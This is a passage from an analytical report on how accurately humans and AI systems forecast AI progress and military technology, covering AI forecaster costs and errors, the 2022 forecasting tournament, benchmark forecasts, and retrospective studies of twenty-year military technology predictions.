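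AI progress may be unusually hard to forecast. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. One such miss proves little, but Alexander describes forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress year after year. Some of the experts he consulted doubt that there is a real problem. If there is, it would affect both human and AI forecasts of military AI that depend on how capable the models become.

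Averaging does not remove errors that all the forecasts share. If n forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of r between them, the average squared error of their mean is r + (1 − r)/n times that of a single forecast. Averaging a hundred forecasts therefore cuts the squared error to 1 per cent if r = 0, but only to about 80 per cent if r = 0.8. A hundred copies of one model reading the same news are probably closer to r = 0.8, and different companies' models may also share much of their training data. Adding weak forecasters can make the combined forecast worse. In summer 2026 the median of all 274 FutureEval bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best.

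No published test gives AI forecasters classified reports. An agency that ran a commercial system on the open internet would reveal its interests through thousands of searches, just as it would by publishing a long list of questions. To avoid this, it would need to run the model on its own secure network, with secret reports and a regularly updated copy of the news. A hostile government could also plant false articles for the software to find, and these could affect forecasts without the forecasting record that fake accounts on a poll would need.

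### What cheap forecasts change

AI systems could let a government forecast many more questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative collected forecasts on 409 questions in total. FutureSearch's best system cost $1.68 per question, so an agency could use it to forecast all 409 in an afternoon for about $690. Forecasting a thousand questions a day for a year would cost about $610,000 with that system, or $200,000 with the Claude system at 55 cents per question. In 2019, SAGE paid its human forecasters about $4 per forecast, and each question needed many forecasts.

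With AI forecasters, a programme could ask about each Chinese drone system, unit and year separately, instead of choosing five questions to stand for the whole issue. Since software can also draft and resolve many questions, people would spend more time deciding what to ask and checking surprising answers.

In the repeated runs on difficult questions, forecasts varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. An agency that ran the system once a day would typically see jumps of 11 points even when nothing had happened, which officials might mistake for real changes. Averaging ten runs a day would cut the jumps to about 4 points but cost ten times as much. Rerunning a question only when relevant news appears would be cheaper. There is also little evidence about how well AI systems update their forecasts, because Metaculus doesn't require bots to do so in FutureEval.

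Human forecasts are still worth having if a programme can afford them. On questions from active prediction markets, Alur and colleagues' system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. The system's forecasts must therefore have contained information that the price did not reflect. An agency could run AI models on every question and ask people to forecast those with the highest stakes or those on which the models disagree.

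No defence or intelligence agency appears to have publicly documented using AI forecasters of this kind. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes changes at the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency to speed up their adoption of AI. These changes make trials plausible, possibly in secret, but are not evidence that any are under way. The closest public precedent is still IARPA's competition, which ended in May 2020, before language models could do this work.

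## Checking accuracy on technology questions a few years ahead

ACE tested political forecasts up to about a year ahead. Researchers have done much less to test the kind of forecast an army needs when buying weapons, which is about technology several years ahead. In the main test so far, people with good records on political questions were about as accurate as specialists across a mixture of subjects. On AI they were less accurate than the specialists, and both groups expected much slower progress than occurred.

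### IARPA's technology market

In June 2013 IARPA started a separate programme, Forecasting Science and Technology (ForeST), to find better ways of combining many experts' judgements about scientific milestones and of generating questions from trends in research papers and patents. One of its contractors, George Mason University, ran a public prediction market called SciCast. The market's questions ranged from the price of Google's computerised glasses to the progress of a DARPA communications project. *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (George Mason University, January 2014) reported that the market gave Amazon slightly more than a 50 per cent chance of using drones for commercial deliveries by the end of 2017.

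SciCast let traders link questions, so that a new forecast on one could update the forecast on another. For example, traders might put the chance of a jam-resistant drone radio by 2028 at 40 per cent, and the chance that an army fields a swarm by 2030 at 50 per cent with the radio and 10 per cent without it. The overall chance of fielding is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. If a successful trial raises the radio forecast to 80 per cent, the software raises the fielding forecast to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, even though nobody has traded on the fielding question.

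The Policy Analysis Market's designers had wanted linked bets too, but they had too few traders for the number of possible combinations. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) describes a solution that stores only the direct links between questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million combined outcomes, but if each question depends directly on at most two others, the software needs no more than 80 probabilities. Links are most useful when there are few trades, because one well-informed forecast can improve several others. However, a badly judged link also spreads errors.

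A poster for the programme, IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, lists more than 10,000 participants and 700 questions, and reports that independent testers found SciCast better than "current accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%". This is weak evidence. IARPA did not name the benchmarks, saying only that it compared SciCast with methods used in universities, industry and intelligence agencies. The 40% figure is also for the best comparison rather than a typical one. The poster invites people to sign up, so IARPA made the claim while the market was still running, and the testers could only have scored questions that had closed early. The poster also doesn't give the number of trades per question, so most of the 700 questions may have had only a few active traders, even with 10,000 registered users.

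Slow resolution was a bigger problem for a two-year programme. ForeST was due to end in June 2015, two and a half years before the Amazon question could close with a "no". Traders in a real-money market also have to wait for their winnings. Suppose a trader is certain that something will happen in three years and can earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere. She will pay no more than 1/1.04³, or 89 cents, for a contract that pays $1, so the price can't reflect her certainty. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) considers paying interest on traders' holdings as a remedy. In a points market, traders who commit points to a question about 2031 can't use them on questions that close sooner.

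SciCast closed before its long-range questions could be resolved. According to Wikipedia's article *SciCast*, the project lost its main IARPA funding, and a reopening planned for autumn 2015 had not happened by January 2016.

### The 2022 tournament

Better evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams on 172 questions about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions.

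The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of these groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations behind the median participant. So forecasting skill seems to carry over to unfamiliar subjects.

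Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median slightly beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend line. In early results, Foretell's crowd did beat its trend lines. A programme should therefore publish a trend line beside its crowd forecast and score both.

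The results for AI were much worse. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the result AI systems later achieved.

| Test | What it measures | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Exam-style questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold-medal performance, which AI systems achieved in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
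| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these had been four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score would have been 0.82 and the experts' 0.58. Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. The four misses are not independent, since language models improved at all these tasks together. There were also few experts. Hadshar counts only five specialists on one of the tournament's other AI questions and nine on another. So the experts' lead over the superforecasters is less certain than the finding that both groups' forecasts were too low.

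The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but they removed 0.01 million.

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict AI benchmark scores for June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected 12.7 per cent on MATH, and many thought anything above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. The best model reached about 50 per cent. On MMLU they expected 57.1 per cent, and the result was 67.5 per cent.

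Steinhardt ran the contest again for 2023, and progress again exceeded the forecasts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters still guessed too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports instead that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did, so this contest does not settle which group forecast better.

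### Forecasts made since 2025

More recent forecasts have been less one-sided. At the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Its last column covers people who also gave a range they were 80 per cent sure would contain the answer, and shows the percentage whose range did. If the forecasters were well calibrated, that figure would be about 80 per cent in every row.

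| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
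| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well, apart from a large miss on Cybench and an overestimate on SWE-bench. They were not a typical group, since AI Digest recruited them mainly from its own followers and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Even with these expectations of fast progress, they underestimated revenue by nearly half.

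Forecasts for 2026 were again too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened. In August 2025 Todd, a writer on AI who was more optimistic than most of the other forecasters, predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 per cent at the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

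The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026.

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, AI experts were more accurate, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments company leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

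*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also predicted faster progress than occurred. It predicted that AI systems would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5 per cent. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, at which rate a development predicted to take a year would take about 18 months. Weighting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. By August 2026 the group put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent.

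The annual State of AI Report has a longer record of misses, to which optimism may have contributed. Of its 69 predictions for the years since 2018, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not. The predictions had no probabilities attached, so nobody can tell whether the 48 per cent success rate reflects poor judgement or is reasonable for deliberately bold guesses.

### Why forecasters misjudged the pace

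Trained forecasters start from past cases, and many fields change very little from year to year. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose such subjects, national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, to give long-range forecasters a chance of success. AI suits that approach poorly. Hadshar quotes a team in the 2022 tournament that split between people who extended the trend of the previous year or two and people who took "the long view", in which AI had disappointed optimists for about 75 years. Both groups used past cases, but the long view gave most weight to decades of slow progress.

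People also misread steady growth. Todd admits to having treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test as a small step, when it is about as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20. The odds of a correct answer make this clearer. Suppose a model starts at 2 per cent and its odds double every six months. Its score after each year would be:

| Year | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | |
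| 1 | 8% | 6 points |
| 2 | 25% | 17 points |
| 3 | 57% | 32 points |
| 4 | 84% | 27 points |

Extending the first year's gain in a straight line would give a forecast of about 19 per cent for year three, far below the real 57. Extending year three's gain the same way would give 89 per cent for year four, which is too high. The same steady progress can therefore lead forecasters to underestimate scores early in a test's life and overestimate them near its end. This may partly explain why forecasters expected too much on SWE-bench. Some argued that scores climb quickly through the middle of the range, and the gains then slowed at about 80 per cent.

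Another error was reasonable at the time. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last or fall back to the older trend. Todd's forecasts were often about halfway between the two, and these proved too low when the faster trend continued. Because this one uncertainty affected nearly every forecast, many misses from the same 18 months are weaker evidence of a general bias than they appear. Similar misses in 2021 and 2022 strengthen the case for a bias.

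Some errors came from wrong guesses about how companies would behave. On Cybench, several forecasters expected companies to hold back high scores because those scores would suggest that a model was good at hacking, but the companies reported them.

People also keep citing old forecasts. The 2022 tournament closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of human-level general AI by 2030. An official who quoted that figure in 2026 would be using a forecast made before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts when a question about AI's impact by 2040 was repeated after nine months. The superforecasters' median date for a system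 that can reliably do eight hours of an expert's software work was 2028, against the experts' 2030, although the superforecasters had been the more cautious group in 2022.

### When the test itself wears out

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how a measure can become unreliable as models improve. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software task, in hours of expert work, that an AI system has a 50 or 80 per cent chance of completing. Since May 2026 METR has warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A forecast about whether a model will reach 40 hours by 2028 may therefore be impossible to check reliably.

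Replacing an outdated test interrupts the data series that forecasters want to extend. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its tests. If one system's time horizon was four times another's on the old version, it was about 5.3 times on the new one. With only seven systems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4.1 to 6.9. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 per cent distortion would take about 31 systems.

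Forecasters who would rather extend the trend in computing power have too little data. Costa collected data on 62 AI systems and found public estimates of training computation for only 8 of the 27 whose developers keep the model private. None of the private systems from 2026 had an estimate. Only 7 of the 62 systems had both an estimate and a METR result.

The organisation behind a measure can also change it. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for AI persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April, so nobody could settle the question. Question writers can reduce these risks by specifying the test version and the spending limit per attempt, and by choosing a backup measure in advance.

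### Capability and adoption

Capability questions are about what the best system can do in a test, while adoption questions are about how widely people use the technology, what they pay for it, or what changes as a result. Forecasters' record is mixed, although people who follow AI often say that forecasters underestimate capability and overestimate adoption.

The 2025 forecasters badly underestimated revenue, a measure of adoption. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the gap, because many of them expected revenue to double or triple and it grew almost fivefold. Most forecasters also slightly underestimated the share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025, which was 5.7 per cent against a forecast of 4.

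Other forecasts of AI's effects were too high. Public concern about technology rose much less than the survey's respondents expected, and the AI Futures Project found that AI had sped up AI research less than *AI 2027* had predicted. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by 2026.

The difference may lie in what adoption requires. A company can start paying for a better language model on the day it comes out, so revenue can follow capability within months. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines need sites, equipment and years of construction, and forecasters were too optimistic about both. Weapons that a factory has to build and soldiers have to learn to use will probably be slow to adopt too. If so, forecasters who respond to past underestimates by raising every AI forecast will set their forecasts about fielding too high. A programme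 should score capability and adoption forecasts separately, and adjust each only on its own record.

### How often to refresh the forecasts

METR added new models to its results on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026. Not every addition set a record, but forecasts can still go out of date within weeks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

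Suppose forecasters expect a measure to double every year, but it actually doubles every four months. After one month the true value is 12 per cent above their forecast, a gap they could easily mistake for measurement error. After three months it is 41 per cent above, and after a year it is four times the forecast. Monthly reviews would let them see the gap growing and correct their assumed growth rate within about three months.

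Capability questions need a review every month, and another when a new model sets a record. Adoption questions can probably be reviewed when quarterly figures come out, and budget questions when the next budget is published. AI forecasters make monthly reviews cheap.

Forecasters can also overreact. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the reported FrontierMath record jumped from 2 to about 25 per cent. Epoch AI found that before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 per cent below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10 per cent above. The 25 per cent figure came from OpenAI's own test, and Epoch's best measurement of o3 was 18.7 per cent. Waiting for an independent result would have helped, though METR, an independent tester, needs at least one or two weeks to test a model.

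*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would build a scored record quickly. Late revisions would make early forecasting look more accurate than it was, so the organisers should keep a copy of each forecast as it stood 24, 12 and six months before the closing date, and publish a separate score for each of those three points.

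## Checking twenty-year forecasts of military technology

A forecast made two years ahead comes too late for most weapons programmes. Kott and Perconti (2018) write in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that a major American programme now commonly takes about two decades to get from a concept to the first working units, and that the underlying science can take another ten years or more. An army that starts work in 2027 on a vehicle meant to survive drone swarms may not have it until 2047, so its planners have to guess at the outset what enemy drones will be able to do by then. Companies, by comparison, mostly forecast technology one to five years ahead.

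Very few people had checked whether such long forecasts were accurate. Kott and Perconti, then the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, could do so because many writers in the 1990s had made forecasts for 2020.

### How Army scientists judged the forecasts

Kott and Perconti searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 and kept five sources that made specific technical predictions. These were a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army study group, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They drew 81 statements from these sources, merging similar ones. O'Hanlon's book contributed to 33 statements and the novel to 12. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air technologies, vague claims such as a "growing role of information", and anything too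 secret to check against public evidence.

A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, developers in any technologically advanced country had built the system and qualified it in tests, a company there was offering it for sale, or someone there was using it, even experimentally. The first criterion is level 8 on the Pentagon's scale of technology readiness. Level 9, the highest, requires success in real missions. Kott and Perconti did not ask for that because it depends on whether a war breaks out, which is a political question.

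The ten judges were senior civilian scientists employed by the Army, all with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience. Each assessed only statements in fields they knew, which produced 637 assessments, or about eight per statement. They could give partial credit, though most of their scores were 0 or 1. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to the best-informed judges and to clear published evidence.

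The average score was 0.76. The table gives the average for each category, with a paraphrased example.

| Category | Average score | One of the statements |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 | An unmanned sensor will process its own data and recognise targets |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 | A cyberattack will deceive the enemy about where forces are |
| Command and control | 0.81 | A commander will see every enemy vehicle on a screen |
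| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 | Swarms of armed drones will destroy many ground targets |
| Protection | 0.67 | Uniforms will protect against chemical and biological agents |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 | A tank, gun or mortar will operate without a crew |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 | A gun will find a target and fire automatically |

The three categories about information averaged 0.87 and the four about physical effects averaged 0.65, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study by Albright, who checked forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributed this to the fact that people in 1967 could already see computing getting steadily cheaper and better.

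The 0.87 does not apply to military AI as a whole. Software that recognises a target belongs with the information technologies, but an autonomous weapon also needs a vehicle, a power supply and a gun. The statement about a gun that fires automatically falls in the category with the worst average.

Kott and Perconti published the individual judges' scores for two statements about robots. Seven of nine judges said it was entirely true that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout, and the others gave it 0.7 and 0.3. Six of eight said it was entirely true that a tank, gun or mortar would operate without a crew. One gave that statement 0.7, and one gave it zero, judging that it had not happened. The judges were all experts looking back at the same public record. The second statement does not specify whether a remote-controlled tank counts, or a prototype that drove round a test range.

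### Why another study found 14 per cent

Fye and colleagues (2013) had found much lower accuracy in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. According to Kott and Perconti, about 38 to 39 per cent of the forecasts in that study succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and only 14 per cent at longer ones. Fye's team had removed forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so the 14 per cent figure does not cover the horizon that matters most to an army.

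Fye's team applied a stricter test of timing than Kott and Perconti. They counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length before or after the year it named. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, that is about seven years either side, or 2013 to 2027. If an army already had the predicted weapon in 2005, Fye's team would have counted a failure and Kott and Perconti a success.

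In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, applied the same 30 per cent rule to 423 forecasts from documents published between 1964 and 2000. Of these, 152 (36 per cent) succeeded. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did slightly better (37 per cent) than ten-year ones (34 per cent), so the steep fall that Fye's team found did not recur. Mullins also counted the forecast events that had happened at any date, early or late, and found 236 (56 per cent).

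| Study | What counted as success | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | The event came close to the forecast year (11 years ahead or more) | 14% |
| Mullins | The event came close to the forecast year (10 years ahead or more) | 36% |
| Mullins | The event happened at any date | 56% |
| Kott and Perconti | The technology existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% |

The gap between the lowest and highest figures is 62 percentage points. About 22 of those points separate two studies that applied the same rule to different forecasts. Another 20, about a third of the gap, come from ignoring the date. The last 20 must come from a looser standard for what counts as coming true, from easier statements, or from the choice of subjects. This division is rough, because seven in ten of Mullins's forecasts were about population, the economy and other subjects outside technology. Still, even the most forgiving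 rule about dates leaves Mullins's forecasts well short of 76 per cent.

Mullins illustrates the looser idea with flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, since somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Kott and Perconti test for existence. They defend this by arguing that armies often wait for a war before buying a new weapon in quantity, and that a technology at level 8 would be ready for production if war came. The test is reasonable for a laboratory director choosing research projects, but much less useful to an official deciding how many anti-drone guns to buy, because a forecast would count as true whether one country had a single qualified prototype or enemy units had 50,000 drones.

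### Easy statements and missing caveats

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed these studies for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had commissioned Mullins's work, and concluded that very little can be learned from them. Most old forecasts are vague. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could mean a program that passes intelligence tests or one that plays good chess. The forecasters rarely gave their confidence, and nobody knows how well a simpler method would have done on the same questions.

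The 76 per cent score is hard to interpret without a comparison, because some of the predictions were easy to get right. O'Hanlon's statements include predictions that computers would be widely used on the battlefield and that satellites and aircraft such as JSTARS would track enemy forces. JSTARS, an American radar plane, had already tracked Iraqi vehicles in the 1991 Gulf War. Mullins found similar cases in older documents, including a 1964 forecast that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in service since 1942. If a third of the 81 statements were near-certainties, the rest would have to average only about 0.64 to produce the same overall score.

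Some of the statements also contradict each other. The novel had an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and O'Hanlon predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would have one. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the authors, reasoning that a novelist isn't trying to be accurate and that O'Hanlon had discussed his uncertainties at length. That is fair to the authors, but a planner in 2000 would have needed to know which of them to believe, and an average over all five doesn't help with that.

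Kott and Perconti removed the expressions of uncertainty from O'Hanlon's forecasts and everyone else's. Where a source wrote that a technology might be available if research went well, they recorded that it would be. The original forecasters may have been well calibrated, but we can't tell from the study. If each statement had been a forecast of 100 per cent and 76 per cent of them came true, the average Brier score would be 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. Someone who had said 76 per cent throughout would have scored 0.18. On the physical technologies alone, complete certainty would have scored 0.35, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent.

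### Missed developments

Kott and Perconti scored only what the forecasters had mentioned, so a forecaster could score well by predicting a few safe things and leaving out everything else. They acknowledge this as a much more serious limitation than their judges' difficulty with vague wording. They add that failing to foresee a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one, because an enemy may get it first.

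Counting the developments that the forecasters missed could lower the score considerably. An average of 0.76 on 81 statements is equivalent to about 62 correct ones. If the forecasters had missed 20 developments of similar importance, they would have foreseen 62 of 101, or 61 per cent. With 40 missed developments, the figure would be 51 per cent. Nobody has counted them, and doing so would probably require agreement on which developments were important.

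STAR21, a 1992 study, forecast technologies for the Army about 15 years ahead. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (2008), Lyons, Chait and Willcox asked the Army's most senior scientists to sort the study's 104 topics into those that were about right, too optimistic, too cautious or wrong, and to add developments it had missed. Very few forecasts were too cautious. The other four groups, including missed developments, were about equal in size, so only about a quarter of the total were right. Without the missed developments, which Kott and Perconti did not count, the figure would have been about a third.

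The biggest omission was the World Wide Web. The section on computing, AI and robotics also missed wireless communications, cyber security, and the use of robots to deal with roadside bombs and search caves. Very small drones were missing too, although a separate STAR21 volume on aircraft had discussed them. The scientists gave both the computing section and the whole study a C.

The 2008 assessment marked down STAR21's forecasts about neural networks, programs that learn from examples, because the networks had "not taken hold, at least not in the Army". That was accurate at the time, but neural networks have since become the basis of nearly all modern AI, including the software that lets drones recognise targets. STAR21 was right about the technology but wrong about when it would arrive, and an official who had stopped funding neural networks because of the 2008 assessment would have made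 a serious mistake.

*The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) suggests a partial answer to the problem of missed developments. For weapons from the longbow to the tank, between 1300 and 2015, Kott measured the energy each could direct at a target per second, per kilogram of the whole system. This measure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. Each technology levelled off, but a new one then took over, so the overall curve stayed fairly smooth. A planner could therefore expect the measure to rise about two and a half times in 20 years without knowing which invention would be responsible.

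Forecasting from past trends works better for guns than for AI, because there are seven centuries of data on firepower, while AI tests tend to stop being useful within a few years. An army also can't work out what to build against an enemy's weapons just from knowing how powerful they will be. For example, a defence that jams a drone's radio link is useless against drones that steer themselves.

### Who did the judging

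The judges all worked for the Army, and the study's conclusion that long-range forecasts can guide research spending suits an Army laboratory. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives reasons for caution about people in this position. It attributes overoptimism in American weapons buying to ordinary biases, the military's "can-do" culture, rivalry between the services, and programme managers who exaggerate to win money.

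These pressures probably affect a programme's own promises more than a later check of what a journalist or novelist wrote. The scientists who gave STAR21 a C also worked for the Army, so Army judges are not always lenient. But they applied a tougher test, often asking whether the Army itself had adopted a technology. Kott and Perconti's most favourable figure deserves more suspicion. By their own judgement, 72 of the 81 statements, or 89 per cent, pointed to a field with significant progress and continuing investment, a standard a weapon could meet for decades without ever working.

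The judges also had to rely on public information, even where they knew that it understated or overstated how advanced a technology was. Kott and Perconti report that this was rarely a problem. But they had already removed the statements that public evidence could not settle, so few problems were to be expected with the rest. A similar check on military AI might have to remove many more statements.

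### Forecasting for procurement

The strongest practical argument for long-range forecasts is that they could stop bad programmes. Kott's example is Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan for a family of lighter, networked vehicles and robots, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. He argues that the Army should have been able to predict in the 1990s that the technology was decades away.

The 81 statements show how hard that would have been. The Army's own study group expected vehicles made of advanced light materials, with much more firepower, mobility and speed than those of the 1990s. O'Hanlon predicted that tanks would be no lighter. Both forecasts were available before the programme started, and the Army acted on the optimistic one. A record of how accurate each forecaster's earlier predictions had been might have helped the Army choose, but nobody had kept one.

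The choice of method may also improve accuracy. In Mullins's data, forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 49 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for expert opinion, although nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single RAND study of 1964. Fye's team had found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins's figures do not support the finding about experts, since only a third of the expert forecasts had come true at any date, against two thirds of those based on numerical trends. Planners would be safer starting from a trend where one exists and asking experts about the rest.

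Kott and Perconti stand by their conclusion. In a paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), they put accuracy at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined" and recommend such forecasts to NATO's research managers. But 76% is a generous minimum. If half-true statements count as failures, their own data give 59 of 81, or 73 per cent, and the timing rule that Fye's team used might well give much less.

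NATO publishes twenty-year forecasts, the latest of which covers 2025 to 2045. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* criticises it for treating new technology as an outside force acting on politics, and argues that politics, culture and institutions also shape which technologies develop. The same objection applies to any forecast that covers only which weapons could exist, because governments decide which of them to fund.

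In *Betting on blue*, another NATO Defense College paper, Connable (2026) argues that good procurement needs forecasts grounded in real-world data and that the data on land warfare are inadequate. As a result, he warns, NATO may not be buying the best equipment even against Russia, its most pressing threat. Connable, who runs a non-profit group that studies battles, recommends systematic analysis of many past battles and uses the new Ground Combat Database to show what this can reveal.

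Connable's argument is compatible with Kott and Perconti's, because they asked whether a weapon will exist and he is concerned with what armies need in order to fight. A buyer has to know both. Suppose planners are 90 per cent sure that self-steering drone swarms will exist by 2047, but think there is only a 30 per cent chance that swarms will decide battles if they do. The chance that the army will face swarms that decide battles is then 27 per cent, and better technology forecasts could raise it to 30 at most, because most of the uncertainty is about combat. Battle records could reduce that uncertainty for tanks and artillery, which have been used in hundreds of battles, but there are still very few battles from which to judge an autonomous swarm.

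## Comparing forecasts about military AI with what happened

Kott and Perconti could check 81 statements because their sources had written about all kinds of weapons. Far fewer people have put probabilities on military AI, and by December 2026 only a handful of those forecasts could be compared with what happened. The main public forecasts come from Foretell and its successors, and from Metaculus.

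### A misleading "100 per cent"

In August 2021, Foretell opened its question about an acknowledged killing by an American autonomous drone. The question's one-year window moved forward every quarter, so a forecast made in November 2021 covered all of 2022. The RAND Forecasting Initiative inherited the question and its rules.

For the scoring period from 24 November to 24 December 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's website gives the crowd's final forecast as 0 per cent "yes" and 100 per cent "no". These figures are probably placeholders, not evidence that forecasters thought an acknowledgement was impossible. On 4 November, less than three weeks before the period began, Page recorded a crowd forecast of 17 per cent "yes", based on 184 forecasts. The site gives the same 0 and 100 for a drone period in August and September, and for *Will there be an organized employee protest*, for which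 Page recorded 25 per cent. The protest page also has impossible dates, with a period that starts in June 2022 and ends in September 2021. The site lists the protest question and both drone periods as awaiting resolution, so the software may show 0 and 100 until someone enters an answer.

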